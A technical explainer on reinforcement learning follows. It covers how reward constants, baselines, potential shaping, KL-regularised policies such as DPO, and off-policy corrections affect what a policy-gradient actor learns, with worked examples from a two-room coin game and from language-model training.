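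Imitation learning has the same problem. Some methods train a classifier to distinguish the agent's behaviour from an expert's and convert its output into a reward, using a formula that may make every reward positive or every reward negative. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compared the choices. With positive rewards, the agents failed every task and their episodes always ran to the time limit. Negative rewards worked well when completing the task was the only way to end an episode, but led to shorter episodes and fewer successes when episodes could also end in other ways. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for such algorithms, includes a pair of tasks much like the stop-or-continue game, one with a reward of +1 everywhere and the other with −1. An algorithm with a built-in bias towards ending episodes does well on one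 and badly on the other, so a good score on only one of them is weak evidence that an algorithm works.

In a task that never ends, the agent cannot exit early, so the constant is harmless in principle. Adding c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every state, as Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reward Centering*. In their example, three states form a loop, and one transition has a reward of 3 while the others have 0. Raising γ from 0.8 to 0.99 raises the values of the first two states from 6.15 and 3.93 to 101.01 and 98.99, but the difference between them only changes from 2.22 to 2.02. Nearly all of the increase is a shared offset that doesn't affect which action is better. A learned value function still has to fit this offset, and Naik and colleagues found that standard methods learn much worse when the rewards contain a large constant. Subtracting the average reward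 first removes this problem.

### Comparing policies by their advantages

Suppose someone knows every advantage in the two-room game but none of the rewards. They could still work out which policy is best, and by how much. This follows from the *performance difference lemma*, which Kakade and Langford proved for any two policies and any distribution of starting states:

J(π′) − J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ A_π(sₜ,aₜ) ]

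Here J is the expected return. The difference in J between the new policy π′ and the old policy π is the expected sum of π's advantages over episodes generated by π′.

Pan and Schölkopf obtain the lemma by averaging their formula for the return over the new policy's episodes. The luck terms average to zero, leaving the old policy's value at the start plus the sum of its advantages. Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, proves it one step at a time. If the agent took only its first action from the new policy and then followed the old one, its gain would be the old policy's advantage for that action. The rest of the difference between the two policies comes from the next state onwards, where the same argument applies.

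In the two-room game, suppose the old policy is the coin-tossing one, which has a return of 51. A new policy that always takes the left door and the better chest collects advantages of 49.5 and 0.5, which add up to 50, so its return is 51 + 50 = 101. A policy that always takes the right door and the better chest collects −49.5 + 0.5 = −49, so its return is 51 − 49 = 2. With 1000 more coins in every chest, the three returns become 1051, 1101 and 1002, but the advantages and the differences between the returns don't change. The advantages therefore determine the difference in return between any two policies, but not whether the best policy earns 101 or 1101.

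The advantages could replace the rewards without changing how policies rank. If the agent receives the coin-tossing policy's advantages as its reward, that policy earns 0 and the best policy earns 50. Every policy's return from the corridor drops by the same 51, so the order stays the same. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) states the general result that using any fixed policy's advantages as rewards preserves the ordering of policies by value from each starting state.

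The lemma only compares policies that start in the same place. In the version with assigned rooms, it correctly gives a 0.5 increase in return for always opening the better chest in either room. We cannot conclude from it that an agent placed in room A will do better than one placed in room B, because that difference is part of V(s₀).

The lemma weights each state by how often the new policy visits it, whereas the policy gradient weights it by how often the current policy does. Kakade and Langford regard this mismatch as a fundamental problem with policy gradients, because the current policy may almost never reach the states where improvement matters most to a better one.

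### Prompts, tasks and turns

A language model that answers single questions is like an agent with an assigned room. In the set-up that Han and Hu describe, prompts come from a fixed distribution and the policy only produces responses. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the value of a prompt is the model's chance of answering it correctly. *BOTS* (2025), a method for selecting training problems, measures a task's difficulty by this probability. The probability is an absolute return. Because no response affects which prompt the model received, it drops out of the expected update as a baseline would.

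Suppose a model solves a hard problem a quarter of the time and an easier one three quarters of the time, and on both the reward is 1 higher for a right answer than for a wrong one. If we treat the response as a choice between right and wrong, the earlier formula for two actions gives an expected update of p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This is 0.1875 for both problems, though it shrinks to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. With BOTS, the training system selects the problems the model practises on, and because this selection is not an action of the model, it has no score.

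A problem's difficulty can still affect the actor when it has the option of declining to answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1, and "I don't know" earns 0. If p is the probability of a right answer, attempting one has an expected return of 2p − 1, which is −0.5 on the hard problem and +0.5 on the easier one. Declining, like stopping in the earlier game, has a return that doesn't depend on difficulty. Difficulty therefore changes the gap in expected return between the two actions, and training favours answering the easier problem and declining the hard one.

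An agent that can choose its tasks also recovers information about their difficulty. If it receives 1 for each solved problem and can pick either of these two, its expected reward is 0.5 higher for the easier one. In self-play training, a *proposer* writes problems for a *solver*, and the proposer's reward determines how difficulty counts. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a common reward of one minus the solver's success rate, used when the solver neither always fails nor always succeeds. This reverses the gap, giving about 0.75 on average for the hard problem and 0.25 for the easier one. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) instead gives 1 for any problem that the solver gets right on some attempts but not all, and 0 otherwise. With enough attempts, both problems would nearly always receive 1, and the proposer would learn only to avoid problems that the solver always or never solves.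 In experiments in both papers, the proposer and the solver share their weights, so the proposer's updates bring information about difficulty into the same network, even though the solver's updates leave it out.

Even a model that doesn't choose its prompt makes earlier choices within its response, because every token changes the state for the next one. If an algebraic approach to a problem succeeds 60% of the time and guessing succeeds 10% of the time, the 0.5 difference in success rate trains the tokens that commit the model to one approach or the other.

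The choices are easier to see in agents that work over many turns, such as those that search files and run programs. For these agents, GRPO uses the group mean as a single baseline for the whole episode. *RTPO* (2026) argues that by a later turn the attempts in a group can be in very different states, so the baseline mixes returns that are not comparable. In the two-room game, a shared baseline of 51 gives the chests in room A weights of 49 and 50, so whichever chest the agent opens becomes more likely.

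This is a problem for individual updates, because room A's high rewards add noise to the updates for the choice of chest, but the expected update is still correct. For the better chest's logit, the expected update is ½ × ½ × 50 − ½ × ½ × 49 = 0.25, the same as if the baseline were the room's own value. *ProCredit* (2026) extends the argument for leave-one-out means to show that the average of the other attempts is a valid baseline for every turn.

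Comparing each turn only with other turns from the same state removes that noise. Credit for reaching a good state then has to come from comparisons at earlier turns. *ProCredit* notes that this works only if the compared attempts took different paths after those turns. If every attempt in a batch went through the left door, the returns at the corridor are all 100 or 101, and nothing in the batch shows that the other door was worth 99 less.

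### The claim restated

For an on-policy actor, a state's contribution to the expected update depends on the differences in expected return between its actions and on how often the policy visits it. Return that all the state's actions share does not affect this contribution, but it does train earlier actions, in proportion to how much they change the probability of reaching the state. The expected update excludes only return that the agent's actions do not influence, such as a sum it receives whatever it does or the advantage of starting in a richer room that it did not choose.

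## Reward functions that an actor cannot tell apart

Moving 99 coins from each chest in room A to the left door changed the rewards of the two-room game but none of its advantages. A single formula covers all changes of this kind and, with one minor addition, every reward change that leaves the advantages the same.

### Potential shaping

Programmers often add small bonuses for progress when the real reward is rare, and this can go wrong. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recalls a bicycle-riding agent from 1998 that earned a bonus for riding towards its goal but no penalty for riding away. It rode in circles around the starting point. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add such bonuses without changing which policies are optimal. The programmer chooses a number Φ(s) for each state, its *potential*,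 and adds the change in potential to the reward of each step:

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential has to be zero once the episode ends. If γ is 1, riding in a circle now earns no net bonus, because the agent loses on the way back what it gained on the way out.

The total bonus from step t onwards is

γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) + γ(γΦ(sₜ₊₂) − Φ(sₜ₊₁)) + …

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only −Φ(sₜ) remains. The return from a state therefore falls by that state's potential, whatever the agent does next. Averaging over episodes gives, for any policy,

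Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s), V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s), A′(s,a) = A(s,a).

Shaping is therefore a baseline applied through the reward. When REINFORCE runs on shaped rewards, it weights each score by Gₜ − Φ(sₜ), the same weight it would use on the original rewards with Φ as its baseline. The weights match in every sample, not just on average. They differ when a time limit cuts off an episode after n steps in a state with a non-zero potential. The bonus then includes an extra γⁿΦ(sₙ), which depends on the state the agent's actions led to.

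The table gives three reward functions for the two-room game with free doors, again with a coin-tossing agent and γ = 1. The middle column uses a potential of 99 in room A and zero elsewhere, and the last column uses the original values as the potential.

| | Original | Φ = 99 in room A | Φ = V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left door, to room A | 0 | 99 | 49.5 |
| Right door, to room B | 0 | 0 | −49.5 |
| Chests in room A | 100 and 101 | 1 and 2 | −0.5 and +0.5 |
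| Chests in room B | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | −0.5 and +0.5 |
| Value of the corridor | 51 | 51 | 0 |
| Value of room A | 100.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Value of room B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

All three have the same advantages. In the last column the rewards are the advantages, and every value is zero.

The columns also give the same expected update for every other policy. Training with exact expected updates from the same initial parameters would therefore produce the same sequence of policies in all three cases.

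In practice, shaping can make learning much faster, but it does so by improving the estimates. A good potential reduces the noise in returns and leaves a learned value function less to learn. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that an algorithm that learns Q-values makes the same updates with shaped rewards as it would with the original rewards and initial Q-values shifted by the potential.

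### Why there are no other cases

Suppose two reward functions, R and R′, give some policy the same advantages in every state. Let r̄(s,a) be the expected reward, over possible next states, for taking action a in state s.

1. Define Φ(s) = V(s) − V′(s). Both values are zero once the episode is over, so Φ is zero there too.
2. An action value is the state's value plus the advantage. The advantages are equal, so Q′(s,a) = V′(s) + A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s).
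3. An action value is also the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Therefore r̄(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)], and the same holds for R′.
4. Putting step 2 and V′ = V − Φ into step 3 gives r̄′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s) − γE[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] = r̄(s,a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s).

The expected rewards therefore differ by potential shaping. Subtracting the values in the table's middle column from the original ones gives that column's potential, which is 0 for the corridor, 99 for room A and 0 for room B.

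The proof fixes only the expected reward of each action, so the reward function can change in one further way. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, paying 10 coins for reaching one and nothing for the other gives the same expected reward as paying 5 coins for reaching either. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues call such a change *S′-redistribution* in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), which is also the source of this proof. The term also covers any change to the reward for a transition that never happens.

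The proof uses the advantages of only one policy. Since shaping preserves every policy's advantages, two reward functions that give one policy the same advantages in all states do so for every policy. Training the actor further, or starting it from different parameters, will not distinguish the two reward functions.

Multiplying every reward by 2 also leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but it doubles the advantages and hence the updates. Ng and colleagues proved that positive scaling and potential shaping are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies without further assumptions about the environment. Any other change makes a suboptimal policy look best in some environment.

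### A constant reward as shaping

In a discounted task that never ends, adding c to every reward is potential shaping with the same potential in every state. A constant potential Φ adds γΦ − Φ = −(1 − γ)Φ to each reward, which equals c when Φ = −c/(1 − γ). Every value then rises by c/(1 − γ), the offset that Naik and colleagues describe, while the advantages stay the same.

With c = 1 and γ = 0.9, the potential is −10 everywhere. If the task can end, the potential after the last step has to be zero, so the last step earns a bonus of 0 + 10 = 10 instead of 1. The larger bonus makes up for the ones the agent misses by stopping, since an endless run of bonuses would be worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If a programmer adds only 1 to the last reward, the agent doesn't get this compensation, and the change is no longer shaping. This is why adding a constant could reverse the better choice in the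 stop-or-continue example.

In an undiscounted task with a fixed number of steps, the potential −c × n(s), where n(s) is the number of steps left, adds exactly c to every reward. This potential is zero when the episode is over, so the task needs no special reward at the end.

### What Q, the advantages and the policy each determine

Skalse and colleagues worked out how much of a reward function we can reconstruct from various quantities computed from it. They assume a known environment with finitely many states and actions, a discount factor below 1, and a reward that may depend on the next state.

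Their Theorem 3.1 shows that the Q-function of a known policy determines the reward up to S′-redistribution. In other words, redistribution changes none of the action values, and any other change to the reward changes some of them. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, there is nothing to redistribute, and Q determines the reward completely.

Theorem 3.3 covers two kinds of stochastic policy. A *Boltzmann-rational* policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(A(s,a)/β), where A is the advantage under an optimal policy and the temperature β sets how random the choice is. An entropy-regularised policy maximises the return plus β times the entropy of its choices. If β is known, each policy determines the reward up to S′-redistribution and potential shaping, because the probabilities from a softmax determine its inputs up to one constant per state. Under the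 Boltzmann-rational policy, β times the difference between two actions' log-probabilities is the action gap, but the probabilities do not determine the level of Q.

An optimal policy determines far less. By Theorem 3.2, a policy that gives every optimal action a positive probability determines only which actions are optimal. Some reward function fits the policy for any choice of state values and any positive shortfall for each suboptimal action. Without the assumption about positive probabilities, even a reward of zero everywhere would be consistent with any policy.

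The table ranks these quantities by how much they determine, leaving out S′-redistribution, which affects none of them.

| Quantity | Changes to the reward that leave it the same | What it determines in the two-room game |
|---|---|---|
| Action values Q | none | all six rewards |
| Advantages | potential shaping | the gaps of 99, 1 and 1 |
| Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised policy, with β known | potential shaping | the rewards up to potential shaping |
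| Optimal policy | any that keep the same actions optimal | the left door and the richer chest in each room |

The actor's training signal belongs in the second row because the expected updates to separate logits determine all the gaps, if the policy visits every state and sometimes takes each action there.

A critic that predicts only V cannot be placed in this ranking, because V and the advantages determine different facts about the rewards. The values 51, 100.5 and 1.5 imply that the chests in room A hold 100.5 coins on average, but not which chest holds more. The gaps determine which one holds more and that the difference is 1 coin, but leave the amount in each chest unknown. The values and the gaps together determine all six rewards.

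An accurate critic's predictions therefore contain exactly the information about expected rewards that the baseline identity removes from the actor's updates.

### The sizes of the gaps

An actor's training signal depends on the size of the gaps between actions as well as their ranking. Suppose we empty the chest in room A that holds 100 coins. The other chest, with 101, is still the better one, but the gap grows from 1 to 101. Under the coin-tossing policy, the expected update for the better chest's logit grows from 0.25 to 25.25. Room A's value also falls to 50.5, which reduces the gap in value between the doors from 99 to 49. The best actions stay the same, so we could not detect the change from an optimal policy.

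An agent in an uncertain environment needs to know the sizes of the rewards to find the best action. Suppose it can take 2 coins for certain, or toss a fair coin and win a prize on heads or nothing on tails. If the prize is 3 coins, the toss is worth 1.5 on average, so the agent should take the 2 coins. If the prize is 5, the toss is worth 2.5, so it should toss. In both cases the prize is the best outcome, 2 coins the next best and nothing the worst, so the agent can't tell which action is better from the order of the outcomes alone.

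Skalse and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about rewards learned from people's comparisons of two episodes. If people always pick the episode with the higher return, their choices reveal only the order of the returns. But if they make fewer mistakes when the returns differ more, their error rate also reveals the size of the difference. Under the usual model with a temperature of 1, people pick the better episode 73% of the time when the returns differ by 1 and 95% of the time when they differ by 3. Noisy choices are therefore more informative than perfect ones, provided there are enough of them and the model of the noise is right.

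The sizes of the gaps mainly affect how fast an unregularised actor learns. In a state with two actions, exact updates bring the probability of the better action towards 1 whether the gap is 1 or 100. 100 small updates with a gap of 2 lead to about the same probabilities as 200 with a gap of 1, so we could not infer the gap from these probabilities without knowing the learning rate and the length of training. If the actor is regularised, however, the gaps determine the probabilities at which its policy settles.

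### What a KL-regularised policy encodes

Developers of language models often penalise the policy for moving away from a *reference policy*, π_ref, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the policy's own responses of the *log-ratio* log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where x is the prompt and y the response. The policy that maximises expected reward minus this penalty is, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it,

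π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for the prompt add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x,y) − β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = β log Z(x)

The right side doesn't contain y, so at the optimum the reward minus β times the log-ratio is the same for every response to a prompt. If this difference were higher for one response than for another, moving a little probability from the second to the first would improve the objective.

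Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. The optimal policy gives them probabilities of 0.881 and 0.119. The log-ratio multiplied by β is then 0.283 for the better response and −0.717 for the worse one. Subtracting these values from the rewards gives the same constant, 0.717, for both responses. With rewards of 101 and 100, the optimal policy would be the same and the constant would be 100.717.

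Someone with access to both policies could therefore recover the difference in reward between any two responses to the same prompt, but not the constant. They could not compare rewards across prompts, because each prompt has its own constant. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues prove that adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Their training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), relies on this result. It treats β times the log-ratio as the reward and fits it to people's choices between pairs of responses. The usual model of such choices depends only on differences in reward, so the unknown constant cancels. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues also point out that β log Z(x) acts like a baseline when a policy-gradient algorithm maximises the same objective.

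A negative log-ratio is not evidence that a response earned a negative reward, because the log-ratio also depends on the constant. In the example, both rewards are at least zero, yet the average of 0.283 and −0.717 is negative. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that the average log-ratio under the reference policy is negative unless the two policies are identical. The paper uses this to explain why DPO often makes even preferred responses less likely when developers have first trained the reference policy on them.

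The same paper treats each token as an action. At the optimum,

β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s,a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

where V* is the optimal value including the penalty. This is potential shaping with Φ = V* and γ = 1. The log-ratios of single tokens therefore determine the reward up to shaping. Added up over a response, they give its total reward minus V* for the prompt, but they don't determine at which tokens the model earned it.

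The log-ratios can still show which tokens made a response better or worse. In one illustration, the researchers took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the job from entry-level to management. The log-ratios of a model trained with DPO identified both errors, although the model was trained only on comparisons of whole summaries. This was a qualitative check on a few examples.

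The paper also describes a language model's logits as an optimal Q-function, which is compatible with the earlier point that a logit is not an estimate of reward. Adding a constant to all the logits in a state leaves the policy unchanged but produces a different Q-function, which belongs to a different reward function. The shift is a potential, and neither the policy nor people's preferences between complete responses can determine it. Any language model is optimal for some reward in this sense, even if no one trained it on that reward, so computing a reward from log-ratios is not evidence that training has reached an optimum.

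*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) sets out when the equality holds. With the KL penalty, it holds for every response the reference policy could produce, so it is useful for training on off-policy data. Without the penalty there is only an inequality, because no response earns more than the optimal value and suboptimal responses earn less by unknown amounts. The equality also requires each action to have a fixed result. Adding a token to a text meets this condition, but calling an outside program whose answer varies does not, and the equality then holds only on average over the possible results.

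### A recovered reward in a changed environment

Someone who recovers a reward function from a policy may want to use it in a different environment, for example to train a real robot with a reward learned in simulation. S′-redistribution is harmless when the environment is fixed, but becomes a serious problem when the reward is transferred this way.

Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability and earns 10 either way. A reward of −540 for reaching X and 560 for reaching Y has the same average, so Q, the advantages and every policy are the same under both reward functions. If the probability of X rises to 60%, the true expected reward is still 10, but the alternative gives 0.6 × (−540) + 0.4 × 560 = −100. We could have chosen the two numbers to produce any other result, because they only have to satisfy two linear equations, one for the old probabilities and one for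 the new, and these always have a solution if the probabilities differ.

Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues states this for all actions at once. Whatever expected rewards we choose for the actions whose transition probabilities have changed, some reward function fits the old data perfectly and gives those expected rewards in the new environment. The theorem describes only what the data fail to rule out. A learning algorithm that prefers simple reward functions may never produce such an extreme case. The theorem doesn't apply if we know that the reward depends only on the state and the action, because the reward then can't be redistributed among next states.

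Potential shaping can still cause failures under that restriction. Suppose we recover the last column of the first table and record its values as rewards for choosing a door, 49.5 for the left and −49.5 for the right. Someone then swaps the rooms behind the doors. An agent trained on the recovered reward still goes left, because its expected return is 49.5 + 0.5 = 50 on the left and −49 on the right. It ends up in room B with 2 coins, when it could have had 101. The recovered reward for the left door included the value of room A, which is no longer behind it. If we had recorded 49.5 as the reward for arriving in room A by either door, and −49.5 for arriving in room B, the agent would have made the right choice.

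Skalse and colleagues suggest that data from several environments could reduce the ambiguity. In the two-room game, the gap between the doors is +99 whether the 99 coins are in room A's chests or come from the left door. After the swap, the gap becomes −99 if the coins are in the chests but stays +99 if they come from the door. Advantages from both versions of the game would therefore show where the 99 coins are, but not whether every chest holds another 1000.

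## When the choice of baseline does change what is learned

The baseline identity applies to the average update when actions come from the current policy. Real training takes finite steps based on a few samples, and the samples often come from an older policy. Under either condition, the baseline can change what the actor learns.

### Same average, same variance, different outcome

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) examines whether a baseline matters only through the variance of the updates. It mainly studies *bandits*, tasks with a single state in which the agent picks one of several "arms", collects its reward and starts again. The main algorithm it studies is the *natural policy gradient*, which rescales the gradient so that the size of a step reflects how much the action probabilities change. For a softmax policy, this algorithm adds the learning rate times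 (r − b)/π(a) to the logit of the chosen arm.

Suppose two arms give rewards of 1 and 0, and the policy pulls the better one with probability p. With baseline b, the logit of the better arm relative to the other changes by (1 − b)/p after a pull of the better arm and by b/(1 − p) after a pull of the worse arm. The expected change is (1 − b) + b = 1 for any baseline. The table shows the individual updates when p = 0.2, leaving out the learning rate.

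| Baseline | Update after better arm (20% of pulls) | Update after worse arm (80% of pulls) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +10 | −1.25 | 1 | 4.5 |
| V = 0.2 | +4 | +0.25 | 1 | 1.5 |
| b* = 0.8 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2.6 | −8 | +3.25 | 1 | 4.5 |

The variance is a quadratic function of the baseline with its minimum at b*, so baselines of −1 and 2.6, which are equally far from b*, give the same variance. But with a baseline of −1, four updates in five make the better arm less likely, and each of them makes another pull of the worse arm more likely. With a learning rate of 1, an agent that starts at p = 0.2 has about a 72% chance of never pulling the better arm. With a baseline of 2.6, most updates make the better arm more likely. After an unlucky update of −8, the agent pulls the worse arm more often, and those pulls push it back toward the better arm.

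Chung and colleagues call the first kind of behaviour *committal* and the second *non-committal*. They prove that with any fixed negative baseline and any fixed learning rate, the agent may pull the worse arm forever. With a baseline of −1, between 5 and 22 of 100 simulated runs settled on the worse arm, and larger learning rates led to more failures. If the baseline is b* + ε for a fixed ε, training can end on the worse arm when ε is below −1 but converges to the better arm when ε is between −1 and 1.

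The level of reward matters even though the data are on-policy. Only r − b enters the update, so a baseline of −1 with rewards of 1 and 0 is equivalent to no baseline with rewards of 2 and 1. If the rewards are 1 and 0 and there is no baseline, pulling the worse arm changes nothing and pulling the better arm always makes that arm more likely, so the agent is sure to learn. Adding 1 to both rewards doesn't change any expected update, but the agent can then get stuck on the worse arm.

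With three arms, even b*, the baseline that minimizes variance, can lead the policy to settle on a suboptimal arm. Chung and colleagues used rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0 and a starting policy that gave these arms probabilities of about 0.6%, 12% and 88%. They ran the algorithm 15 times with each baseline. With b* − ½, the policies quickly became deterministic, and some settled on the arm worth 0.7. Some runs with b* also settled on that arm. Every run with b* + ½ or V reached the best arm.

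This happens because b* weights rare actions heavily. Suppose the policy nearly always pulls the 0.7 arm and the other two are equally rare. Then b* is close to 0.5, the average of the other two arms' rewards of 1 and 0, so each pull of the 0.7 arm enters the update with a weight of about +0.2 and makes that arm still more likely. With V as the baseline, the same pull gets almost no weight, because V is close to 0.7. Chung and colleagues prove that in this bandit b* can lead to the wrong arm, while another baseline with more variance reaches the best arm with probability 1.

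These failure proofs apply to the natural gradient, which divides by the action's probability and so takes very large steps after rare actions. Chung and colleagues prove a convergence result for the ordinary policy gradient with two arms, but they still saw committal and non-committal behaviour when they simulated it. In tasks with several states, two sets of baselines with equal variance led to clearly different performance.

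### Why V avoids the trap

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei, Chung and colleagues, 2023) explains why V works in this setting. Without a baseline and with positive rewards, the stochastic natural gradient has a positive probability of converging to a suboptimal policy. With V as the baseline, the same method converges to the optimal policy with probability 1, and the shortfall in expected reward after t steps shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

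Subtracting V changes how quickly a run of unlucky samples can make the policy deterministic. Lower variance, the usual explanation, can't account for the difference, because the variance of the natural gradient grows without limit as the policy becomes nearly deterministic, whether or not the algorithm subtracts V.

Suppose the agent pulls the same suboptimal arm t times in a row. Without a baseline, each pull raises that arm's logit by at least a fixed amount, so the probability of pulling any other arm shrinks exponentially in t. The sum of these probabilities is finite, so the agent may never try another arm.

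With V as the baseline, the weight on each pull is r(a) − V. This is the sum of the reward gaps between the arm and each alternative, weighted by the alternatives' probabilities, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1 it can't exceed 1 − π(a). An arm with a probability of 0.99 gets a weight of at most 0.01. The logit therefore grows only like log t, and the probability of trying another arm shrinks no faster than 1/t. Because the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … is infinite, the agent is guaranteed to try another arm eventually. Once it finds a better one and pulls it more often, V rises above the original arm's reward, and that arm starts to lose probability.

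Reaching the best arm can take a long time. Mei and colleagues simulated 20 arms with noisy rewards, where the best arm had a mean reward of 0.97 and the next best 0.95, and started the policy with a probability of 0.88 on the second-best arm. The agent stayed on that arm for about eight million steps before it moved to the best one. The theorem also assumes that the algorithm uses the true V, whereas in practice it uses a critic's estimate.

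### A bandit with a moving value estimate

In a blog post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, Turner and Einhorn argue that updates using such estimates may contribute to mode collapse, a policy's loss of variety, as when a language model keeps returning to one topic. In their bandit, a model completes "We had a" with "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. Each word starts with a probability of ½, and the value estimate V̂ starts at 0. Each step adds the reward minus V̂ to the chosen word's logit, then sets V̂ to that reward.

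| Step | Word | Reward minus V̂ | Probability of "wedding" afterwards | New V̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wedding | +1 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 2 | party | −0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| 3 | party | 0 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| 4 | wedding | +0.5 | 0.88 | 1 |

Whenever "party" lowers the estimate, the next "wedding" again receives a reward above it. The logit of "wedding" therefore rises without limit, which Turner and Einhorn attribute to the moving estimate.

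We can test the argument by replacing the estimate with the exact value, V = p + 0.5(1 − p), where p is the probability of "wedding". "Wedding" then has an advantage of 0.5(1 − p) and "party" one of −0.5p. On average, each step widens the gap between the two logits by p × 0.5(1 − p) + (1 − p) × 0.5p = p(1 − p). With the moving estimate, the gap widens by 0.5 whenever the current word differs from the previous one. If we ignore the small change in policy between the two steps, this happens with probability 2p(1 − p), so the average increase is also p(1 − p). The previous reward is a noisy but valid baseline because it is independent of the current word and equals V on average.

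The collapse therefore comes from the lack of regularisation, not from the moving estimate. Without regularisation, even a small gap is enough to make the policy deterministic. Commenters on the post made similar objections, pointing instead to exploration and the estimate's learning rate.

Turner replied that his proposed alternative converges in the same bandit even with a constant learning rate. This is true, but the alternative changes what the algorithm optimises. It subtracts an estimate of the chosen word's own Q, so the baseline depends on the sampled action, and it adds no correction term. Once the estimates are accurate, every update is zero. By then each word's logit has risen by that word's reward, and "wedding" has a probability of 0.62. The resulting policy is also the optimal policy under a KL penalty with β = 1 and the initial policy as the reference. In a test on a repeated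 prisoner's dilemma with a very small transformer, PPO quickly learned the best strategy, while the alternative learned mixed strategies that varied between runs and may have been drifting towards uniform choice.

The initial error in V̂ is a more serious problem, because when rewards are large, an untrained critic's first few errors can permanently fix the model's choice. Suppose both rewards are 100 higher and the model happens to choose "party" first. With V̂ = 0, the logit for "party" rises by 100.5, and the model will practically never choose "wedding" again. If V̂ had started at the true value of 100.75, the logit would have fallen by 0.25.

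### Samples from another policy

Committal behaviour arises because each update affects which actions the agent samples next. Chung and colleagues show that convergence is guaranteed if a separate sampling policy gives every action a large enough probability. But if the data come from another policy and are not corrected for the difference, the average score is no longer zero.

In the earlier example, the policy picks two actions with probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, their rewards are 1 and 3, and the expected on-policy update to the first logit is −0.375. Now suppose the data contain both actions equally often and the algorithm doesn't correct for this. The first logit's scores of +0.75 and −0.25 then average 0.25, so raising the baseline by 1 lowers the expected update by 0.25.

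The expected update to the logit of action a then has two parts. Let μ be the policy that generated the data and r̄ the average reward in the data:

μ(a)(r(a) − r̄) + (r̄ − b)(μ(a) − π(a))

The first part depends only on how the action's reward compares with the average. The second part depends on the level of reward. The second part is zero if the data are on-policy, because μ and π are then equal, or if the baseline is the average reward in the data.

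| Rewards | Baseline | Part from differences | Part from level | Update to the first logit | Probability of the first action after long training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | none | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 101 and 103 | none | −0.5 | +25.5 | +25 | 0.495 |

In the top row, the agent learns nothing, although one action's reward is three times the other's. With no baseline and positive rewards, uncorrected training moves the policy toward the data's action frequencies reweighted by reward. Here that target is 1 to 3, which the policy already matches. Adding 100 to both rewards changes the target to 101 to 103, so the policy moves from 75% on the better action to an almost even split and ends up imitating the data.

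In general, adding a constant to every reward adds that constant times the average score under μ to the expected update. This average is the gradient that supervised training on the same data would follow. *TAPERED OFF-POLICY REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare et al., 2025) expresses this effect as a KL divergence between the data policy and the current one. A negative baseline pulls the policy towards the data, and a positive one pushes it away.

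### Lowering or raising the baseline

Lowering the probability of responses in a fixed dataset can ruin a policy. In on-policy training, a response that has become unlikely is rarely sampled again, so the updates against it stop. With a fixed dataset, the same failures keep appearing, and uncorrected REINFORCE keeps lowering their log-probabilities, which have no lower limit. Le Roux and colleagues showed this by training Meta's Llama 3 8B language model on 16 sampled solutions to each problem in a set of grade-school math questions. With rewards of +1 and −1 and no correction, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, and by the end most outputs were degenerate text.

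One remedy is to lower the baseline. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, study uncorrected updates weighted by r − V, where V is now an adjustable number rather than a state value. They prove that the policy improves if V is no higher than the expected reward. A lower V puts more weight on successes and less on failures. They found this helpful off-policy, both in a bandit and in training language models on reasoning tasks. An algorithm can safely use both successes and failures on-policy. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that lowering the baseline from the group mean is the same as adding a term that trains the model to imitate an older version of itself.

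*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) independently compared asymmetric REINFORCE with GRPO. In one off-policy setting, asymmetric REINFORCE averaged 48.4% on seven mathematics benchmarks, against 46.4% for GRPO. It scored higher on four of them, including grade-school problems, but lower on all three sets of competition problems from the AMC and AIME.

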